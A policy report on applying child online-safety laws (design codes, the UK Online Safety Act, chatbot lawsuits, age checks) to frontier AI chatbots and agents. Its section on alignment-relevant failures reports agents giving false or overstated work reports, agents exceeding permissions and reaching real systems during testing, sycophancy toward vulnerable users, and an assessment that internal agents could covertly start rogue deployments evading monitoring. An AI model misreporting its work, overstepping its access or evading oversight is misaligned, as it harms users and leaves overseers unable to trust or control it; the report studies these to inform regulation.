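# Whether legal tools built for social media can govern frontier AI systems

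## The four legal tools and the failures at issue

Over roughly the past six years, lawmakers and courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have developed four kinds of legal tool to make social media safer, mostly for children: age-appropriate design codes, duty-of-care statutes, lawsuits over defective design and deceptive marketing, and rules for app stores and devices. Legislators, state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of the US states) and bereaved families are now trying to apply these tools to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or using websites over many steps with little supervision, are starting to fall within their scope too. The leading chatbots and agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can be used for many tasks their developers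 did not specify. How well the tools carry over depends on the wording of particular laws and on which of a model's failures is at issue.

### The tools

A design code is a law or statutory code that requires companies to design online services with children's interests in mind. Design codes responded to the complaint that companies built social media for adults, children used it anyway, and the default settings harvested their data and kept them scrolling. Britain's Children's Code came first, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data-protection regulator, enforces it. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act follows the British model, treats anyone under 18 as a child, and makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcement. Ruggeri (2025), in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, identifies two provisions that could apply to chatbots: a ban on using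 children's data in ways materially detrimental to their health, and a ban on dark patterns (manipulative interface designs) that nudge minors into harmful behaviour. Design codes apply before harm occurs, while a company is still deciding how a service will work.

In ordinary law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Online-safety statutes use the term for a more administrative duty, under which a company must assess a list of risks on its service and reduce them, and a regulator checks that it has. Platforms had been deleting harmful posts one at a time, by their own rules and at their own pace, and the new duty made them answerable for the whole system. The main example is the UK's Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Its requirements include "highly effective" age assurance (any method of estimating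 or verifying a user's age) for services that carry pornography or other material harmful to children. Enforcement of the age-assurance requirement began in July 2025, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) from CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics. The duty applies before any harm occurs, but the regulator can fine a company only after finding a breach.

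Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed. Plaintiffs who sued social media companies over harmful posts kept losing, for reasons the next part explains, so they turned to product design, specifically the features that hold a child's attention. Injured users, their families and state attorneys general bring these cases. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, compares the two best-known suits over teenagers' suicides, *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and finds nearly identical claims in both: defective design, failure to warn, negligence, and deceptive or unfair trade practices. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more followed in October, two months after Meta's child-safety settlement,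 which *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts at $18 billion. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the new accusations resemble the ones Meta had just settled.

App-store rules shift the task of establishing a user's age away from individual apps. Social media companies had asked users for a birth date, children had lied, and the companies could claim not to know their ages. California's AB 1043 requires operating systems and app stores to collect information indicating the user's age, and the state attorney general enforces it. The rule applies earlier than the other tools, before the user opens the app. It also supports other laws. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, adds its special protections for minors only when the operator "knows"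 the user is under 18, so an age signal from the store could determine whether those protections apply.

### The legal background

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute of 1996, protects online services from liability as publishers of content that others provide. Many suits against platforms failed because of it, including some nominally about addictive design. A chatbot's reply has no outside author in the usual sense, so this protection may not apply. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that no court had ruled on the point by October 2025.

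The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict speech, and an award of damages for speech can count as a restriction. It therefore bears on lawsuits that treat a chatbot's words as a defect, and on any law that makes people prove their age before reading something. Courts largely struck down the age-check laws of the 1990s on this ground. The Supreme Court loosened this limit in June 2025, when it allowed a Texas law requiring age checks on adult websites.

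Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a harm it could have foreseen. An AI company might be negligent, for instance, if it released a chatbot without adequate safety testing.

Strict liability focuses on the product, so a maker can be liable without proof of carelessness if a design defect (a flaw in the design itself, rather than a mistake in making one unit) leaves the product unreasonably dangerous and someone gets hurt. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. The law firm Baker McKenzie finds that people suing over chatbots typically combine product-liability claims with negligence claims, which makes sense while it is unclear whether a chatbot is legally a product.

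### How a frontier model differs from a platform

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, filters, web access and other components. The distinction matters because a law can cover a system without covering the models it uses.

The most obvious difference from social media is that the model writes the content itself. CSMaP notes that most of the twenty-odd US state laws on pornography and age apply once a substantial share of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot has no fixed body of content from which to calculate that share. Nor can anyone screen its replies in advance, because it writes each one in response to a particular user.

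A frontier AI system also talks to one person at a time. Any of the people who see a harmful social media post may report it, but a harmful conversation usually has only one reader, who may be the person least able to see what is wrong with it.

The model also has no fixed purpose. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health, and two thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. A law that covered only products marketed as companions or therapists would miss most of that use.

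Developers can also give the model tools, such as memory, a browser, or control of a computer. The model then works as an agent and can hurt people who never signed up to use it, not just its users. A social platform might show a user instructions for breaking into a database, while an agent might carry out the break-in itself.

Distribution is different too. One company can build a customer-service bot on a model that another company runs, which makes it unclear which company is "the provider" under a statute. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. An order against the developer has no effect on copies that other people have already downloaded.

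The last difference has the least precedent in social media. A frontier model can do damage before or without any public release, while its developer uses it internally for research, testing or its own work, whereas a platform with no users spreads nothing. At least one state has addressed internal use, through a transparency law for AI developers that draws little on social media regulation. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they govern internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

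### Alignment-relevant failures

An alignment-relevant failure is harmful behaviour that comes from what a model learned in training or from how it pursues a task. In misuse, by contrast, the model works as intended and a person uses it to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by intent. In misuse the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, and in misalignment the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not want. The paper defines "knowingly" very broadly, but the test still raises two problems for legal purposes. A court has no good way of finding out what a model knew. It is also not obvious that a sycophantic model went against anyone's intent, since sycophancy may be just what a training process that rewarded users' approval would produce. The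 wider definition given first avoids both problems. It also matches the usage of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which counted sycophancy as misalignment in the broad sense in its 2025 pilot risk report.

Some cases are on the border between misuse and alignment-relevant failure. When a suicidal teenager asks a chatbot about suicide methods, the case is an alignment-relevant failure if the conversation contained clear signs of crisis and the model's training led it to comply anyway. A defendant will still want to call it misuse, because the request, read literally, is an instruction to help cause harm.

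Five failures serve as test cases for the tools.

The first failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, when the user is vulnerable. Sycophancy irritates most people, but for someone sliding into delusion, it removes the check that other people's disbelief ordinarily provides. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) connects this mechanism to cognitive models of psychosis. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, then used another model to grade the new replies. Rates of sycophantic behaviour ranged from 9.9% to 37.6%, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates don't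 show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. They do show that it persists in models released well after those that caused the original harm.

The next failure is safeguards that weaken in long conversations. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse during a 21-turn chat about everyday matters. The signs either all came in one message at turn 21 or were scattered through the chat. When the signs came together, four of the six models tested (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) replied as the support workers thought they should in 26–59% of conversations. When the signs were scattered, they did so in only 3–6%. Since the chats were the same length, the scattering caused the drop. Moore and colleagues varied the length itself, and found that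 adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test that consists of one explicit message would miss both weaknesses. The two Claude models that Peart and colleagues tested did much better on scattered signs, at 59–87%, which suggests that a good part of the failure is avoidable and could matter a great deal to a plaintiff.

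Agents can fail by deceiving users about completed work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent said it had repaired a database set-up when its routine was discarding every instruction. Some of these claims may be mistakes rather than deception, and the study did not try to establish intent, but they mislead the person relying on the report either way.

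Agents also exceed their permissions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, calls this "overreach" in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and grades it by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes mild cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real-world systems during safety testing. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later attributed its own incidents partly to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a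 task. Overreach becomes loss of control when the operator cannot stop the system promptly.

The fifth failure is a covertly misaligned model in internal use, which works against its developer while appearing to do its job. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other failures. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it highly robust. This conclusion is a judgement about what could have happened. The exercise was also not a full audit, because the companies could redact non-public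 information and withdraw without any announcement. In the incidents METR has documented elsewhere, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught every one. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### Four questions for every tool

Statutes define the services they cover, and these definitions come from social media. Peart and colleagues say general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the narrow definitions in the Online Safety Act. A model used only internally has no public users and may not be a "service" in any sense that a regulator could act on.

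The law does not recognise the harm that some of these failures cause. California and New York require companion chatbots to respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but most of the scattered signs of distress in the Oxford experiment would not fit that description. A false report about a software repair harms nobody's health and usually wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, so a law about children's wellbeing does not cover it and a lawsuit would hardly be worth filing.

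The tools differ in when they take effect. A design code or a duty of care applies while the company can still change its plans. A lawsuit can take years, and the developer may have retired the model by then. Compensation also works only if the harm is small enough for someone to pay for. That is a fair assumption for most products, but it is doubtful for an uncontrolled AI agent in other companies' systems.

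Remedies that change only the interface don't affect the model's training or the other products that run on the model. Two examples are SB 243's requirement that chatbots suggest a break to minors every three hours, and age gates, which restrict who can use a product. After the *Garcia* suit, Public Knowledge reports, Character.AI gave users under 18 a separate, more restrictive model, but adults kept the old arrangement. Training can reduce some of the failures at issue. Anthropic investigated why its models had explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and found that more alignment training reduced this tendency on a held-out test.

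## Age-appropriate design codes

Design codes grew out of data-protection law, so most of their duties concern how a company handles a child's information and which settings it turns on by default. A few clauses also cover how the product treats the child. These clauses matter most for chatbots, but courts have blocked nearly all of them in California.

### What the British and Californian codes ask of a chatbot

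Britain's Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021, covers online services "likely to be accessed by children". Its fifteen standards set out how the Information Commissioner's Office expects companies to apply data-protection law to under-18s. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act uses the same phrase and lists six indicators for deciding which services it covers. A service needs to meet only one, under *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the latest ruling on the act from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some indicators concern content, such as cartoons or celebrities that appeal to children, but one is met if "a significant number of children" routinely use the service. General chatbots almost certainly meet that one. Public Knowledge cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 70% of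 teenagers had used generative AI.

This test has an advantage over definitions written for social media because it doesn't depend on what the service is for or who writes the content. But it covers only services that children can reach, so it excludes models that developers run only internally.

Both codes call for an impact assessment. British companies must "assess and mitigate risks" to children from their use of data, and California asked for much the same, including risks from product design, algorithms and harmful content. Of all the duties in the two codes, this is the closest to a safety test before release. The British regulator applied it to a chatbot in October 2023, when it issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, which is built into Snapchat. It thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly those aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote a fuller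 assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator accepted it and closed the case without a penalty. So the duty does apply to a general chatbot, and it can make a company look for risks it had skipped. But the case was about how well Snap had assessed data risks, so My AI could have passed even if it flattered teenagers.

The default settings must be "high privacy" in Britain and offer "a high level of privacy" in California, unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting. For the girl's account, that would plausibly mean conversations that nobody else can see and no sharing of her location. These duties concern only data and settings. They may affect emotional dependence by limiting memory, since a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations makes a poorer confidant. But they don't govern what the model tells her, so it can still assure her that her friends don't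 deserve her, even with every privacy setting at its strictest.

The bar on harmful uses of data applies to the conversation itself, because a chatbot can't answer a child without using what the child has typed, and much of that is personal information. The British standard forbids uses "shown to be detrimental" to children's wellbeing or contrary to official advice. California forbade any use that the company "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Frattone and Ruggeri's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* argues that the California wording rules out carrying on conversations that make suicidal thoughts worse. In Adam Raine's case the evidence of knowledge was strong, since OpenAI's logs tracked 213 mentions of suicide and 42 discussions of hanging. Both rules are harder to apply to everyday sycophancy. A company has much less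 reason to know that a chatbot will harm a teenager by taking her side in a quarrel, and under the British wording somebody would first have to show the harm.

Developers train models partly on users' conversations and ratings, and training on approval is one likely source of sycophancy. A less noticed clause in California's code might have done more to address this. It would have stopped companies from using a child's information for any reason other than the one they collected it for, unless they could show a compelling reason in children's best interests. On a natural reading, a company that collected a child's messages to answer them could not then have trained its next model on them. The clause would have kept children's approval out of the training data, but not adults'.

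The two codes differ more on manipulation. The British standard on nudging forbids techniques that lead children to hand over "unnecessary personal data" or weaken their privacy protections. A chatbot that pleads with the girl not to log off breaches neither prohibition, although the guidance on harmful uses of data warns against features that use a child's data to hold her attention. California also banned dark patterns that encourage a child to take "any action" the company has reason to know is materially detrimental to her. Frattone and Ruggeri classify ChatGPT's line "I'm here if you want to talk more" as a dark pattern, an emotional nudge to keep a suicidal boy talking.

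That reading depends on the act's definition of a dark pattern as "a user interface designed or manipulated" so that it substantially impairs the user's choice. It isn't obvious that a sentence composed by a model is part of the interface, or that anyone designed it. The argument is strongest for engagement-seeking, where a developer may have tuned the model to prolong conversations, and weaker for sycophancy that no one intended.

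### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022, before the act took effect. A federal district court blocked the whole act in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order but kept the impact assessment requirement blocked under the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the distinction between rules that make companies police content and ordinary privacy rules, which often raise no constitutional problem. That distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, because the product is largely content.

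The district court blocked the entire act again in March 2025, reasoning that a company can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without examining its content. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law across all its applications, so it had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the legitimate ones. It had argued mainly about companies that publish content and had built no record on the ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps California pointed to, which children might also use and which the act would treat the same way. The Ninth Circuit also lifted the block on the age-estimation requirement, partly because a business can skip it by giving every user the child's privacy protections.

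Five clauses stayed blocked as too vague, because a law must give fair notice of what it forbids. Four concern the use of children's data, including the bar on harmful uses and the limit on reuse, and the fifth concerns dark patterns. The court could not tell what counts as "materially detrimental". California offered clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, but the judges asked about "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". They also noted that the clauses refer to "a child" in the singular, so a product with millions of young users could break the law through one child's reaction. Family courts apply the phrase "best interests" to one child with a full factual record, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

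Most of what a sycophantic chatbot does to teenagers falls in the uncertain middle that worried the judges. They lose sleep, a friendship or some of their judgement, and the effect varies enormously from child to child. Frattone and Ruggeri wrote in October 2025 that nobody had challenged the clauses on harmful data use and dark patterns, but the district court had blocked both in March 2025.

The ruling took effect on 3 April 2026. Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what came into force: age estimation, high-privacy defaults, notices a child can understand, an obvious signal when a parent is monitoring or tracking the child, limits on collecting precise location, and tools for exercising privacy rights. However, the rule on defaults contains the phrase "best interests", and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age Appropriate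 Design Code Are Effective* reports that NetChoice appears to regard it as blocked too. The case went back to the district court, and NetChoice's public timeline lists no ruling after March, so this appears to be the position in December 2026. Enforcement may take longer. The state agreed to a temporary stay when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the 2024 decision, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

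One surviving duty, which requires businesses to enforce the "policies, and community standards" they publish, might apply to a model's behaviour. Several AI developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and some of these say that the model should not flatter users. If such a document counts as a policy, the developer of a persistently sycophantic model could be in breach. This argument is untested, and accepting it would give developers a good reason to publish less.

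A legislature can also fix vagueness. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the act, points out that California could delete the unclear words and keep the substance. It adds that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use those words. Holland & Knight warns that other states' codes do use them, which exposes those codes to the same challenge. Maryland's code, passed in 2024, is the most likely target because it relies on children's "best interests", and NetChoice sued over it in early 2025. Nebraska and Vermont passed their codes later that year, and Vermont's is due to take effect in January 2027. South Carolina passed its code in February 2026, and NetChoice sued within days.

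### Laws written for companion chatbots

Legislators have meanwhile begun to regulate models' behaviour directly. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, sustain a relationship and meet "a user's social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, since the definition does not require the company to market the product as a companion. Every operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For users it knew to be minors, an operator also had to disclose that they were talking to AI, suggest breaks and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, but none of these duties concerns sycophancy.

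Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the provisions on minors with far more ambitious ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July. In April, an industry coalition had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) also called it "an important step in the right direction".

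The final text of SB 1119 (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps the structure of a design code. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must assess the risks, document its evaluations and reduce the risks it finds. By default, the chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, sends no push notifications, and stops after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

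The larger departure is that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. For our 15-year-old, these clauses cover emotional dependence and engagement-seeking better than anything in the older codes. Adam's Law also redefines a dark pattern as "a design choice", which removes the difficulty about interfaces.

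The law covers sycophancy less completely. A model can reinforce a user's delusion without praising the user, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are watching. The flattery clause would not cover that, so the operator would have to identify it in the risk assessment. The law counts psychological harm in that assessment only if it is severe and would affect "a reasonable child". That wording seems to respond to the Ninth Circuit's objection to basing liability on one child's reaction, but it also weakens the protection for unusually vulnerable children, whom sycophancy is most likely to hurt.

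The law better addresses safeguards that weaken in long conversations. A one-hour cap limits how long a single chat can grow. For users aged 16 and over, an operator can't provide memory by default unless it has controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures", and the text suggests limits on multi-turn conversations as one such control. Without memory, a chatbot can't connect a worrying remark today with last week's conversation, so the law exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

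Independent auditors will check compliance, and from 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm. But the requirement to take "reasonable measures" lets the operator choose the method. It might retrain the model, or it might leave the model unchanged and filter its replies or add instructions for children's accounts. The duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to users, which may not be the company that trained the model. The law exempts tools that an organisation offers only to its own staff.

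Adam's Law may have a First Amendment problem because its risk assessment resembles the one the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. The state can argue that an operator is evaluating its own product rather than other people's speech, but that argument depends on how courts classify a chatbot's output. KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* reports that by early December, Google, Meta and TikTok had challenged in court some of the child-safety restrictions California plans to introduce in January.

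Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, Eichen and Leong report, so it avoids arguments over what counts as a companion. A New York bill, S 5668, would make operators strictly liable if they fail to follow its safety measures and a minor then self-harms.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. It would also require age verification and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and it would back these rules with criminal penalties. Public Knowledge objects that the bill's definition covers any chatbot whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer", which describes every modern language model. On that reading, minors would also lose access to the chatbots they use for homework. The bill remains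 a proposal.

### Telling children from adults

All these laws depend on sorting users by age. A company can ask for a government identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, infer it from behaviour such as writing style and hours of use, or rely on someone else's check. Under Adam's Law, an operator first uses the age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. If the girl opens the chatbot in a web browser, there may be no signal, and the operator must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law reject a self-declared age but accept face estimation, identity documents and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

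Face estimation is the easiest of these methods to measure, and it is imprecise around age 18. NIST, the US standards agency, tested six systems for its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). The average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a test a decade earlier, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. An average error of three years makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Companies can set the pass mark well above 18, for example at 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for an identity document. This catches more minors but also requires many young adults to show identification.

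Even a fairly accurate age check misclassifies many adults, because most users are adults. If a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and the check is wrong one time in ten for both minors and adults, it flags 90 minors and 90 adults. Half the people it treats as children are therefore adults, and the ten minors it misses get the adult version.

The effect of misjudging a user's age depends on the law. Under California's design code, an adult mistaken for a child gets stricter privacy settings and may never notice. Under Adam's Law, the same adult loses the chatbot's memory, is limited to two hours a day, and must prove their age to lift either restriction. The GUARD Act would bar that adult from AI companions until they proved their age. For a child mistaken for an adult, the result is much the same under all three: the protections don't apply, and the company may honestly believe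 it has complied.

This difference could also matter in court. The Ninth Circuit was not very concerned about age estimation, partly because businesses could avoid it by protecting everyone. Adam's Law offers a similar choice, but an operator that protects everyone cannot lift the time limits for any user until it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. A general chatbot that stopped all its users after two hours would soon ask them for identification, so operators have less choice than the law appears to give them. However, California showed the Ninth Circuit evidence of age-estimation methods that need no extra data, and the lower court had wrongly assumed that every method did.

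### Effects on products and on children's access

Design codes have probably changed products. In the summer of 2021, just before companies had to comply with the British code, Instagram began making younger teenagers' new accounts private by default, TikTok stopped sending them late-evening notifications, and YouTube turned autoplay off for under-18s. The timing suggests that the code contributed, although the US Congress was pressing the same companies at the time. All three changes concern settings, which a company can alter quickly and a regulator can check by opening an account. A model's tendency to flatter users is harder to change and much harder to inspect.

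Nobody can yet say whether design codes leave children who use chatbots better off. In its analysis of a companion bill to Adam's Law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) called the full effects of children turning to AI in place of people "unknown", but noted that many studies and reports point to addictive use. The main duties under Adam's Law haven't started. Its audits may eventually supply some evidence, though the reports that go to the attorney general stay confidential.

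The most persistent objection to these laws is that companies will find it cheaper to exclude minors than to protect them. Public Knowledge makes this objection to the GUARD Act, arguing that it would deprive teenagers of the expressive and educational uses of AI while leaving companies free to neglect safety for everyone else. Newsom gave a similar reason in 2025 for vetoing a bill that would have barred chatbots from minors unless the operator could ensure the chatbots wouldn't engage in harmful conversations. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after the *Garcia* suit, having earlier tried a more restrictive model for them. Adam's Law strengthens the incentive to exclude minors, since an operator that keeps children out avoids the risk assessment and owes little beyond the age check and a published description of it.

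Separating users by age can also lead companies to loosen restrictions for adults. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam Raine's death. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and would allow erotica for adults behind an age gate. Chatbot sycophancy harms adults too, including the 18 people whose delusional conversations supplied the test cases for *DelusionEval*.

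Supporters of design codes can reply that bans exclude children, while a well-made code gives companies a lawful way to keep serving them. Public Knowledge prefers a separate version for minors to a ban. Frattone and Ruggeri point to the British code's principle of progressive autonomy, under which safeguards should follow a child's growing maturity without disappearing at 16 or 17. Adam's Law applies a little of this. It lets parents lift the time limits, requires the power to disable access only for under-16s, and makes it easier for older teenagers to continue past conversations. It also states that a chatbot may give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, so operators need not block those subjects to be safe. The reply is persuasive about what the law permits but less so about what companies will choose, because serving teenagers would have to justify the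 cost of assessments and audits and the risk of being sued.

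## Duty-of-care statutes and one-to-one chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also starts from risk assessment, but it protects adults as well as children, and it lets the regulator, Ofcom, impose fines that are large even for the biggest companies. Parliament designed it for material that people post for each other or find through a search engine. A private conversation with a chatbot may involve neither. Whether the Act applies can then depend on things such as whether the chatbot ran a search before replying.

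### How the Online Safety Act works

The UK's Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let people share material with one another. Search services let people search more than one website or database. Both kinds fall under the Act if they have links with the UK (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). The third kind is services that publish pornography, whose main duty is to keep children out with highly effective age checks.

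A user-to-user or search service must first assess the risk that its users will come across illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risk from content that is legal but harmful to them. Green (2026) notes in *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* that the service must update its assessment before making any significant change. A social network must therefore do so before it adds a chatbot or lets an existing one edit photographs.

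The company must then take proportionate measures against the risks it has found. The strictest illegal-content duties cover "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, weapons offences and assisting suicide. Services must prevent children from accessing pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must protect them from bullying, hateful and violent content. A residual category, "non-designated content", covers any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The illegal-content duties have applied since March 2025 and the children's duties since 25 July 2025.

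Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures for meeting the duty. A company may protect its users in other ways, but if it adopts the recommended measures, it is treated as having met its duty. Companies therefore have a strong reason to adopt those measures and little reason to do more.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service or make internet providers block it. Green reports that by late January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One was against an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs, for lacking robust age checks.

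### When the Act covers a chatbot

Ofcom first set out its position in November 2024, after the death of an American teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot (the death that led to the *Garcia* suit) and after users of a chatbot platform made bots imitating two dead British girls. Its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) describes several ways a chatbot can come under the Act. A service is a user-to-user service if it lets users share the chatbot's output with other users, has a group chat that includes the bot, or lets users build their own chatbots and offer them to others. Most companion platforms do the last of these. A chatbot that draws on live results from several websites is a search service. One that can generate pornographic images, video or audio must check users' ages.

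A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, as Ofcom confirms in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). But most leading assistants can now search the web, and that alone makes them search services for part of what they do. The Oxford researchers who tested safeguarding in long conversations therefore oversimplified when they put general-purpose assistants outside the Act.

The Online Safety Act may cover a chatbot without covering everything the chatbot writes. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the main safety duties apply only to AI output that users share with each other or encounter in or through search results. Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant how to hide weight loss from her parents. If the assistant searches several sites and summarises them, the children's duties apply to the answer. They don't apply if it writes much the same answer from what the model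 learned in training, even though she can't tell the difference and has no reason to care.

The pornography rule covers images, video and audio, so a chatbot that writes sexual role-play only in text doesn't have to check users' ages under that rule.

The chatbot conversations these statutes don't cover are a large and growing part of children's lives online. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) found that children had overtaken adults in chatbot use (about two thirds of adults use them) and that both groups use chatbots for companionship.

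### Grok, X and Novi

In late 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into X, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes large numbers of these images on X, including some of children. Because the Grok account on X produced the images and users shared them there, they counted as user-generated content, and the Act treated them the same way as images a person had made with editing software.

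Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's announcement, X said by 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X responded quickly, before any finding against it. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed, because the public outcry was enormous and regulators elsewhere were also acting, including the European Commission, which opened its own case on 26 January.

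Grok was also available as a separate app and website, where a user could make an image without sharing it with other users. On 3 February Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images there. It could examine only whether standalone Grok needed age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office did not face this limit, because data-protection law covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it. It opened an investigation into X and xAI under that law, also on 3 February.

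Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly, without even a provisional decision after nine months. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some age-gated pornography on X had remained open to accounts without proof of age, and that X fixed this when told. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

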